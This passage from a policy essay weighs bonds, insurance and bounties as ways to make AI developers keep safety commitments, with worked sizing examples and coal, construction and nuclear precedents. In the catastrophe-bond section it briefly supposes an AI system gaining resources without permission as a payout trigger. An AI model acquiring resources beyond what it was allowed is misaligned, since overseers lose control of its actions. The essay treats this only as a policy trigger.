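At the federal level, six AI and chip companies signed a joint commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. Common Dreams describes it as voluntary and nonbinding, so a company that breaks it forfeits nothing. Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. thezvi calls it a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal, and doubts that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Depending on its final wording, such a bill could replace the state penalties described above.

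Amodei has since set out five principles for legislation. According to Mathur, they include independent testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and regulators with the power to block a model's release or even its training. None of the five requires developers to post money. The Common Dreams article comes closer, proposing that insurance and compensation funds be a condition of a federal licence. No legislature appears to have enacted a bond that a developer would forfeit for breaking a safety commitment, and the best-developed financial proposals for AI have other purposes.

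### Bonds that pay after a disaster

An AI catastrophe bond would pay for damage that ordinary insurers can't cover, using money that its investors lose if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on, and one disaster could cost more than any of them could pay.

The proposal in AI Frontiers considers several triggers for payment. A court judgment against the developer would identify the responsible party fairly accurately, but victims might wait years for their money. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be quicker, but someone would have to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying when AI-related losses across the industry pass a certain total would avoid arguments over whose model was to blame, but it would also weaken each developer's reason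 to be careful. The proposal suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

If five developers each paid investors about $10 million a year, at a coupon of 10% to 14%, they could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover for the whole industry. The article suggests this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

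At these sizes, the surcharge tied to a developer's safety rating would be a weak incentive. If a better rating cut the coupon by four percentage points, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year. The same article says leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

A related design, the AI risk bond, lets each developer define the harmful AI behaviour that would trigger a payout. Investors' money sits in escrow and goes to the victims if that behaviour occurs. Independent auditors assess how carefully the developer manages its risks, and investors use those assessments to decide what return to demand.

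If a safe investment returns r for each dollar and the bond has a probability p of losing everything, investors who care only about their average return need at least r/(1 − p) per dollar when no loss occurs. If r is 1.04, the bond must pay about 6.1% interest when p is 2% and about 9.5% when p is 5%. On a $100 million bond, the developer of the riskier system would pay about $3.4 million more a year than the developer of the safer one. Investors who dislike risk would want higher rates from both developers.

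The same calculation shows a problem with letting developers write their own triggers. The design relies on investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is too narrow or vague. But investors lose money only when the trigger is met, so a narrow trigger makes the bond safer for them and they should accept a lower return. Victims would want a broad trigger, but they don't buy the bonds. The auditors would have to insist on broader triggers against the wishes of the developer and perhaps the investors.

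A developer could in principle make a broken promise the trigger. The instrument still wouldn't be a safety bond, because the developer would decide whether to keep the promise, and the investors would lose their money if the developer broke it. Sureties protect themselves against this with an indemnity agreement, which these investors don't have.

### Paying whoever proves the breach

Fine-insured bounties, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed for enforcing ordinary criminal law, are closer to a bond on conduct. The government sets a fine for breaking a rule and requires everyone subject to the rule to have an insurer that will pay the fine. Whoever proves a violation collects it as a bounty.

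Under such a scheme, an AI developer that secretly skipped a required safety test might be fined $100 million. An employee who proved the violation could collect that sum from the developer's insurer. The insurer would therefore want to inspect the developer beforehand, charge careless developers more, and perhaps make them repay part of any fine. The fine would apply even if nobody had been harmed, and the insurer would pay it even if the developer had run out of money.

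Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that much of the evidence is inside the companies, and the bounty helps with this problem. But such large rewards could tempt people to fabricate evidence, and an employee who notices that a colleague is about to skip a test might gain more by letting it happen than by speaking up. A smaller bounty, with the rest of the fine going to the government, would reduce these temptations but give people less reason to risk reporting their employer.

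The table compares these arrangements with California's fine and with an AI safety bond.

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | What triggers the loss | Who is paid | Reward for keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bond | Investors, who receive a coupon | A defined disaster | People harmed | Indirect, through a lower surcharge |
| AI risk bond | Investors, who receive interest | Harmful AI behaviour that the developer defined | People harmed | Indirect, through lower interest |
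| Fine-insured bounty | An insurer, which the developer pays | A proven breach of a rule | Whoever proves it | Direct if the developer must repay the insurer, otherwise through premiums |
| California's fine | The developer, afterwards | A proven violation, including of its own framework | The state | Direct, but at most $1 million per violation |
| AI safety bond | The developer or a surety, in advance | A proven breach of a published commitment | Not yet settled | Direct, up to what the developer itself would lose |

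Catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds mainly put a price on harm. They could still be useful, because victims need compensation even when a developer has kept all its promises.

### When no payment could be enough

The Common Dreams article makes the more basic objection that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe that threatens humanity. It concludes that only regulation in advance will work, including licences, independent tests and the legal power to stop a company. It still calls for insurance and compensation funds, presumably for disasters with survivors to compensate.

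The objection is strong against catastrophe bonds. Half a billion dollars would be a trivial sum after a disaster that killed millions of people.

It is weaker against a bond on a commitment, because the obligee can call such a bond before any harm occurs. A coal regulator can collect the bond on an abandoned mine without waiting for a landslide. Similarly, a developer could forfeit an AI safety bond by releasing a model without running the tests it had promised, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

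Such a bond only has to outweigh the gain from the breach, allowing for the chance that nobody proves it. It doesn't have to match the damage, which for an AI catastrophe could be more money than exists. A developer that cares only about its average profit will keep its promise if q × B is greater than G, where q is the probability that someone proves the breach, B is how much of its own money the developer would then lose, and G is its gain from the breach.

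A bond slightly above $1.2 billion would be enough to deter a developer that would save $1.2 billion by breaking its promise to pause, if it were certain to be caught. If it had an even chance of being caught, the bond would have to exceed $2.4 billion. That is about five times AI Frontiers' highest estimate of what the whole industry could initially raise through catastrophe bonds, but the largest developers could plausibly afford it.

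Forfeiting the bond would not undo the breach, however. A developer can't recall its model weights once it has released them for anyone to download. If it believed a rival was about to overtake it, it might decide that the release was worth losing the bond. Common Dreams is therefore right that a regulator needs the power to stop a release. A bond could make developers less likely to test that power, but only if someone can discover the broken promise in time.

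## Testing the precedents against AI safety commitments

Some broken promises are harder to detect than others. A contractor can't hide a half-built school, but an AI developer could weaken the protection of its model weights without outsiders noticing. The table compares the older arrangements on this and six other factors that affected how well they worked.

| | Construction bond | Coal surety bond | Coal self-bond | Nuclear trust |
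|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task specified? | Yes, in the contract and drawings | Yes, in the reclamation plan | Yes, in the reclamation plan | Yes for radioactivity; other site costs are separate |
| Is its cost estimable? | Yes, from other builders' bids | Usually, except for lasting water pollution | Usually, with the same exception | Roughly; the NRC's formula often gives too little |
| Is a default visible? | Abandonment is; poor work causes disputes | Often, though an idle mine may or may not be in default | Often, with the same doubt | Slowly, since the owner can take up to 60 years |
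| Can someone else do the work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, specialist firms |
| Is the money safe if the firm fails? | Yes, if the surety is sound | Yes, up to the bond amount, if the surety is sound | No | Yes, but only what is already in the trust |
| Does anyone revise the amount? | Seldom necessary on a short job | Yes, every few years | Yes, every few years | Yes, using updated prices |
| Is the holder willing to call it? | Usually, because the owner wants the building | Usually, unless the bond is too small or the surety too weak | Wyoming was not | Little need, because the money is already set aside |

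Coal self-bonds and coal surety bonds guaranteed the same kind of work under the same reclamation rules. They differed only in whether the money was safe and whether the holder was willing to call the bond. The two were connected, since Wyoming was reluctant to enforce the rules against Alpha partly because it could expect to collect so little. Detailed reclamation plans and regular inspections didn't make up for the missing money.

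An AI safety bond would need good answers to the same questions, and the answers depend heavily on what the developer promises. The next table covers three possible promises: to publish an evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it, to keep model weights under a stated level of security, and to withhold a model until its safeguards pass a stated test.

| | Publish an evaluation | Secure the weights | Withhold the model |
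|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task specified? | Yes, if the promise names the tests and the contents of the report | Partly; a list of controls is clear, but "secure" is not | Only if the promise fixes the test, the pass mark and the judge |
| Is its cost estimable? | Yes, from evaluators' quotes | Partly, because attackers improve | There is no work to price, only lost profit |
| Is a default visible? | Yes, on the day of release | Rarely, without inspections | Yes for a public release, no for use inside the company |
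| Can someone else do the work? | Yes, with access to the model | Some of it | No |
| Is the money safe if the firm fails? | Only if it is outside the firm | Only if it is outside the firm | Only if it is outside the firm |
| Does the amount need revising? | For each new model | Regularly | For each new model, and as revenue grows |
| Would the holder be willing to call it? | Probably | Less so, because an announcement could help thieves | Doubtful, if the government depends on the developer |

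### Publishing an evaluation

Of the AI safety commitments, publishing an evaluation is the most like finishing a bonded construction project, such as a school. The developer and the obligee, which could be a regulator or an independent trustee, can agree on the tests and the report's required contents. If the developer releases the model without a report, the obligee can hire an outside evaluator to run the missing tests, much as a surety hires a replacement builder.

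The evaluator would need access to the model, which an unwilling developer could refuse. The bond agreement would therefore have to grant access in advance, along with the right to publish the results. It would also have to cover inadequate evaluations. If a developer published two vague pages as its evaluation, the resulting dispute would resemble the one over Southern Concrete's slow deliveries. A list of required contents and a short period for correcting mistakes should settle most such disputes.

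A bond that covered only the cost of the tests would still be too small. Suppose the tests cost $5 million and delay the release by two weeks, and the developer loses $250 million in profit each week. With a $5 million bond, the obligee could pay for the tests, but the developer would gain about $500 million by skipping them. A builder who walks off a job usually stops getting paid, but a developer's customers may pay for an untested model. A testing bond therefore needs to include a penalty on top of the cost of the tests.

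### Securing the weights

A theft of model weights doesn't prove that a developer broke its promise, because a skilled attacker might defeat every control the developer had promised to use. And a developer that neglects its controls may go years without a theft. The bond should therefore depend on things an inspector can check, such as how many employees can copy the weights and whether the company logs each attempt. The inspector would need regular access to the developer's systems, just as coal inspectors have regular access to mines.

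An outside security firm could supply some missing controls, but only with the developer's cooperation, and it couldn't recover stolen weights. Calling the bond could also do harm, because announcing that a developer had left its weights poorly protected would help thieves find a target. The obligee would have to give notice privately, allow a short time for repairs and publish its reasons afterwards.

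Like water treatment at a mine, this promise has no natural end date, so a surety might agree to guarantee it only a year at a time. The NRC's rule for nuclear surety bonds would then be worth copying. A surety that declined to renew would have to pay the full amount into a trust unless the developer found a replacement. The trust would hold the money against a future breach and return it if the developer kept its promise.

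### Withholding a model

If a developer broke a promise to delay releasing a model, the obligee could spend the forfeited bond on monitoring misuse or compensating victims, but it couldn't pay someone else to withhold the model. The bond must therefore work as a penalty based on what the developer gains by releasing early.

Someone other than the developer also needs to judge whether the promise has been kept. "Until safeguards pass" means little if the developer chooses the test after seeing the results, or can lower the pass mark when a competitor gets ahead. The agreement should name an outside tester and fix the pass mark before the developer knows how the model performs. It should also specify whether using the model inside the company counts as a release, because outsiders could easily miss internal use.

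A one-time penalty also leaves the developer with no further financial reason to withdraw the model once it has lost the whole bond. The obligee could instead take the money in instalments. If early release is worth $250 million a week, the developer might forfeit an initial sum for the breach and then $300 million for every week the model stayed available. Withdrawing the model would be cheaper than keeping it available. Instalments wouldn't help if the developer had let anyone download the weights, since it couldn't withdraw them.

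### Bonds sized for the worst case

Economists have designed bonds for activities whose dangers nobody can yet estimate. *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities* (Perrings, 1989) deals with unexpected harms like the severe birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide. A company has too little reason to look for such harms in advance, because it may never have to pay for them.

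Perrings proposed that an environmental authority set the bond, B, using two amounts:

B = f(E + C)

E is the expected cost of the activity's familiar effects, which the authority can estimate from experience. C is the conjectured cost of its unprecedented effects. For C, the authority uses the outcome that stands out as very bad and fairly believable, even if it can't give that outcome a probability. The function f means only that a larger total produces a larger bond. The authority recalculates the bond as it learns more.

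In a simple case, the bond equals E + C. If a new chemical plant's ordinary pollution should cost $20 million and the worst plausible accident would cost $500 million, the bond is $520 million. At 5% interest, the company gives up $26 million a year by leaving that money with the authority. If research then shows that the worst accident would cost only $100 million, the bond falls to $120 million and the lost interest to $6 million a year. The company would therefore be willing to spend up to $20 million on research that was sure to reduce the bond by this much for one year.

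The bond can also delay a launch. In Perrings's model, a company goes ahead only if its expected profit, after an ordinary return on its capital, covers the lost interest. If the chemical plant would earn $15 million a year above that return, the company would wait until research had brought the bond down to $300 million, or give up.

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) developed this into a broader proposal. A firm would pay directly for the damage it was known to cause and deposit a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. It would get the bond back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the suspected damage had not happened or would not happen. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the firm.

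In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) explained why ordinary insurance isn't enough. Insurers can price the risk of car crashes because they know roughly how often crashes happen, but the probability of harm from a new chemical may be unknown. Costanza and Cornwell cited the Miller Act's construction bonds as a precedent and proposed a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds. They also thought a bond would influence a firm more than the threat of a lawsuit would, because the firm has to find the money while it is still deciding what to do. They cited studies which found that the point at which people learn about a cost matters more than how large they expect it to be.

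Much of this fits AI, since developers release models whose effects have few precedents. But the worst case is too large for a bond to cover. If a regulator valued each life at $10 million and thought a model might kill a million people, the bond would be $10 trillion. Even at 4% interest, keeping that much in escrow would cost $400 billion a year. No developer could pay that, so the bond would amount to a ban. A ban may be the right policy for a model with a serious chance of killing that many people, but a government can impose one directly.

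Perrings's version could give a smaller sum, because it ignores outcomes that nobody finds believable. But people disagree strongly about which AI disasters are believable, and their opinions can change suddenly. Perrings observed that the Chernobyl nuclear accident may not have changed the probability of similar accidents at similar plants, but it greatly changed how easily people could imagine them. An accident at one AI developer could raise every other developer's bond at once, when investors might be least willing to lend them the money.

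Refunds would be difficult too. A factory owner may be able to show that years of monitoring found no poison in a river, but an AI developer can't easily show that a model will never help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's own biological tests established neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Developers might never get their bonds back if they had to prove their models safe, and regulators might never be able to keep a bond if they had to prove the models dangerous.

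Shifting the burden of proof works better when the bond covers conduct, because a developer can prove that it ran a test or restricted access to its weights even if it can't prove that the model is harmless. The agreement could require the developer to file the evidence by a fixed date and treat missing evidence as a default. This rule would be fairer if the developer knew from the start which records to file, since introducing it without warning would be unfair to one that had kept its promises privately.

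### What can go wrong with a bond

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991; published in *Ecological Economics* in 1993) draws on employment research to look for weaknesses in such bonds. An employer can ask workers to post a bond that they lose if they are caught shirking. Economists had already studied why this often doesn't work, and Shogren and colleagues applied three of the reasons to pollution: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

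Moral hazard means that people behave worse when others bear the consequences or can't see what they are doing. A developer might hide a breach, or choose research that makes its model look safe. Perrings warned that company-funded research would tend to play down environmental costs. He proposed that the public authority keep the interest on the bond and spend it on its own research. For AI, the interest could pay for independent evaluators.

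The obligee can also misbehave. An employer that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking, and a regulator short of money might be too eager to find a breach. The agreement could remove that temptation by sending forfeited money to a separate fund for safety testing or victims. The fund's managers shouldn't decide whether a breach has occurred.

A firm faces a liquidity constraint if it can't raise the money for a bond even though its project is worthwhile. Costanza and Cornwell accepted that bonds favour large businesses and called this "exactly the desired effect", because a firm that can't cover the damage it might cause shouldn't pass the cost to the public. They suggested that small firms could join together to provide bonds, or switch to safer activities.

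If every AI developer had to post a bond covering the worst case, only a few giants could remain in business, and regulators might come to depend on them. A bond based on the gain from a breach is easier on small firms. A developer with $50 million in annual revenue has much less to gain from releasing a model early than one with $65 billion, so it needs a much smaller bond. The disadvantage is that a small developer's model could be just as dangerous.

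Legal restrictions matter most for the promise to withhold a model. American courts generally won't enforce a contractual penalty far above the loss a breach causes, and the obligee may have lost nothing if the model proves harmless. A private agreement to forfeit billions could therefore fail in court. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the bond a condition of releasing certain models and setting the forfeiture in law.

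Shogren and colleagues' main example was farm pollution, where fertiliser can wash into a river from many farms and it is hard to tell how much came from each. It could be just as hard to divide responsibility for an AI disaster among developers if the people who caused it had used several companies' models. Bonds on conduct largely avoid this problem because the obligee only has to show what a developer did, not what harm followed.

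The paper also considers alternatives to bonds from employment research. One is to pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would lower their income. A government could do something similar by reserving valuable contracts for developers that keep their promises. Another alternative is a tournament, in which the best performers win a prize. But Wang and colleagues' scorers often disagreed, so companies would have good grounds to contest their rankings.

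### How large would the penalty have to be?

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Suppose that selling a new model would raise the annual profit of a developer this size by $13 billion, a fifth of its revenue. Releasing the model three months early would then be worth about $3.25 billion. If there were a 50% chance that someone would discover the breach and the obligee would call the bond, the bond would have to exceed $3.25 billion ÷ 0.5 = $6.5 billion to deter the early release.

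The fifth and the 50% are assumptions. A fifth may be too high, because customers who buy the new model may stop paying for the old one. It may be too low if an early release wins customers who stay for years. The table shows how the minimum bond changes, in billions of dollars.

| Extra profit as a share of revenue | Gain from releasing three months early | Bond if the chance of losing it is 25% | Bond if the chance is 50% | Bond if the chance is 90% |
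|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 6.5 | 26.0 | 13.0 | 7.2 |

The minimum ranges from under $2 billion to $26 billion, so regulators should not treat the middle estimate of $6.5 billion as precise. In the table, raising the chance of detecting a breach from 50% to 90% cuts that estimate by $2.9 billion. If tying up money costs the developer 5% a year, this saves it about $144 million annually, which could pay for many inspectors.

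If developers can lose their bonds by mistake, the bond must be larger to deter a breach. Suppose a developer that keeps its promise still has a 5% chance of losing the bond. Breaking the promise then raises that chance by only 45 percentage points, to 50%, so the bond must exceed $3.25 billion ÷ 0.45, or about $7.2 billion. A developer that keeps its promise would lose about $360 million on average, which would give it good reason to oppose the scheme unless the rules for proving a breach were very clear.

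A $6.5 billion bond would be very large by the standards of existing bonds. It would equal almost two-thirds of the $10.2 billion in bonds that GAO counted for all American coal mines in 2017, and 13 to 19 times the collateral that AI Frontiers estimated five developers could initially support through catastrophe bonds. But it would equal about five weeks of sales for a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue.

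The surety industry would struggle to provide a $6.5 billion bond. The Treasury limits a surety to 10% of its capital and surplus on any one bond, so a surety would need $65 billion to write this one alone. Even Liberty Mutual's combined limit in 2023 would have covered only two-fifths of it. Several sureties could share the bond, but sureties normally expect no losses, and here the developer could deliberately cause the loss whenever that was profitable. They would probably demand collateral for the full amount, and the developer might as well give that collateral directly to the obligee.

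Public works have already reached similar limits. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that bonds for the full cost of very large projects were pricing out bidders, so some states cut their requirements, in some cases to a quarter or a third of the cost. A smaller construction bond can still pay for a lot of building, but a smaller penalty may do much less to deter a developer. If a regulator cut the $6.5 billion bond to a third, the developer would face an expected loss of about $1.1 billion against a gain of $3.25 billion, and would probably release the model.

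Construction law offers a simpler way to post the money. Costanza and Cornwell describe how contractors under the Miller Act could deposit US government bonds or notes instead of buying a surety bond. The contractor signed a power of attorney that let the government collect on the securities after a default, and got them back if it finished the job. An AI developer could do the same and avoid a surety's fee, which Costanza and Cornwell put at 1% to 5% of the bond, or $65 million to $325 million in this example.

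The developer would still lose the chance to use the money. Costanza and Cornwell expected this cost to be minimal on average, because the bond earns interest. That seems wrong for a fast-growing AI company. If government securities pay 4% and the developer could earn 15% by buying more computers, a $6.5 billion deposit would cost it $715 million a year. Their claim also weakens their argument, because a firm that loses almost nothing while the authority holds its money has less reason to hurry its safety research.

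### Company shares and guarantees as collateral

A developer with little spare cash but a high valuation might offer its own shares instead. If it pledged $10 billion of shares for a $6.5 billion bond, a serious accident could halve the share price, leaving only $5 billion to cover the bond. Trying to sell so many shares at once could push the price down further. The coal companies' net worth was similarly unreliable because it depended on the price of coal.

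Shares might still discourage a developer from breaking its promise while the company was doing well. They would be especially useful if they belonged to the executives who decided whether to release the model, since they would then be risking their own money. But the obligee would have a conflict of interest if it could end up owning a large stake in the company it was supposed to punish. Executives' shares make more sense as an extra penalty than as a substitute for outside money.

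A guarantee from another company offers less protection if both companies are likely to get into trouble together. Arch and Peabody used their own subsidiaries as guarantors, and the subsidiaries got into trouble along with them. An AI developer might offer a guarantee from a chipmaker or cloud company that had invested in it, but a collapse in demand for AI could hurt both the developer and the guarantor. A letter of credit from a bank with little lending to AI companies would be much safer. Regulators would also have to add up all the guarantees each company had given, because one cloud company might back several developers, just as coal companies promised self-bonds to several states.

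### Raising the bond before trouble starts

Costanza and Cornwell noted in 1992 that some mine bonds were so low that companies found it cheaper to default than to restore the land, and blamed simple oversights. The later record suggests that the problem is harder to fix, because by the time regulators notice that a bond is too low, the operator often can no longer afford a larger one, as happened in Utah.

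An AI safety bond would also have to grow. On the assumptions above, the minimum is a tenth of annual revenue, so a developer whose revenue doubled to $130 billion would need a $13 billion bond. It could probably afford the increase by then, so the agreement should contain the formula from the beginning. The developer should deposit the extra money before it starts training its next model, just as a coal operator must post a bond before it disturbs the ground.

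A fall in a developer's revenue shouldn't automatically reduce its bond. Wyoming could justify a smaller coal bond when fuel became cheaper, because reclamation would cost less. But a developer whose revenue has halved may be more tempted to rush out a model that could save the company. The obligee should keep the bond at its old amount at least until the developer has either released that model with its safeguards in place or abandoned it.

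A struggling developer might need its deposit to pay its staff, but if the obligee returned the deposit whenever a developer was in trouble, the bond would disappear when it was most likely to be needed. The obligee could reasonably release part of the money if the developer gave up something in return, for example by deleting the weights of the model it had promised to withhold.

### A regulator that needs the developer

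Wyoming tolerated Alpha's missing bond because it needed the company to keep working. A government might likewise choose to ignore an AI developer's known breach because its tax offices or armed forces use the developer's models, or because it fears that a foreign competitor would overtake the company.

The developer would take this into account. The 50% in the sizing example combines the chance that someone discovers the breach with the chance that the obligee then calls the bond. If each is about 70%, the combined chance is about half. If the obligee would act on only 20% of the breaches it learned about, the combined chance would fall to 14%, and the minimum bond would rise from about $6.5 billion to $23 billion. A developer could therefore make the bond much less effective by becoming indispensable, without getting better at hiding its conduct.

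Depositing the money beforehand makes enforcement easier. Wyoming's main threat was to close Alpha's mines, which might have destroyed the company. An obligee that already holds $6.5 billion can keep it while the developer continues serving its customers. The loss would hurt a developer with $65 billion in revenue, but would probably not ruin it if its financial plans did not rely on the deposit.

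It would also help if the government departments that use a developer's models did not decide whether it had broken its promise. Costanza and Cornwell saw a case for a completely independent agency to run environmental bonds. For AI bonds, an independent panel could make the decision by a deadline and publish its reasons. Ministers might still put pressure on the panel, but they would have to do so more openly than if one of their own officials could leave the matter undecided.

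### Are rich developers different?

The coal companies had borrowed heavily before their market collapsed. A leading AI developer may have rapidly growing revenue and investors willing to put in more money, so a court could make it pay for a broken promise. In that case, a $6.5 billion fine should deter it about as well as a $6.5 billion bond, and the developer could use the money productively in the meantime. This is a strong argument for raising today's small fines before creating a complicated bond system.

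But it depends on the government collecting the fine quickly. If the developer delays payment through five years of appeals and values money at 10% a year, a $6.5 billion fine costs it only about $4 billion in today's terms. With a 50% chance of having to pay, its average loss is about $2 billion, which is less than the $3.25 billion it gains. Charging interest on the unpaid fine would reduce this problem. With a deposit, the obligee already has the money, so the developer has the stronger reason to settle quickly.

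A developer with high revenue can also have large obligations. Anthropic's reported non-cancellable computing commitments total roughly $414 billion, more than six years of revenue at the rate Reuters reported. The payments are spread over a decade, and the company's revenue may grow enough to cover them. But if its sales fell, the commitments could leave it as financially exposed as Alpha, Arch and Peabody were after their 2011 acquisitions. Those companies had also looked strong when they made their promises.

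Wealth is a weak reason to exempt a company from posting a bond because it makes the bond easier to afford, as the Bureau of Land Management argued about hard-rock mines. An AI developer that says it can easily pay $6.5 billion should find it easier than most to deposit some of that sum.

Boyd treats financial assurance as a complement to legal liability, and a government could combine the two for AI developers. It might require a developer to deposit $2 billion in government securities and also set a fine of up to $4.5 billion. A healthy developer would have $6.5 billion at risk, but a failing one would have only the deposit to lose, which might not stop it from releasing a model that could earn it $3.25 billion.
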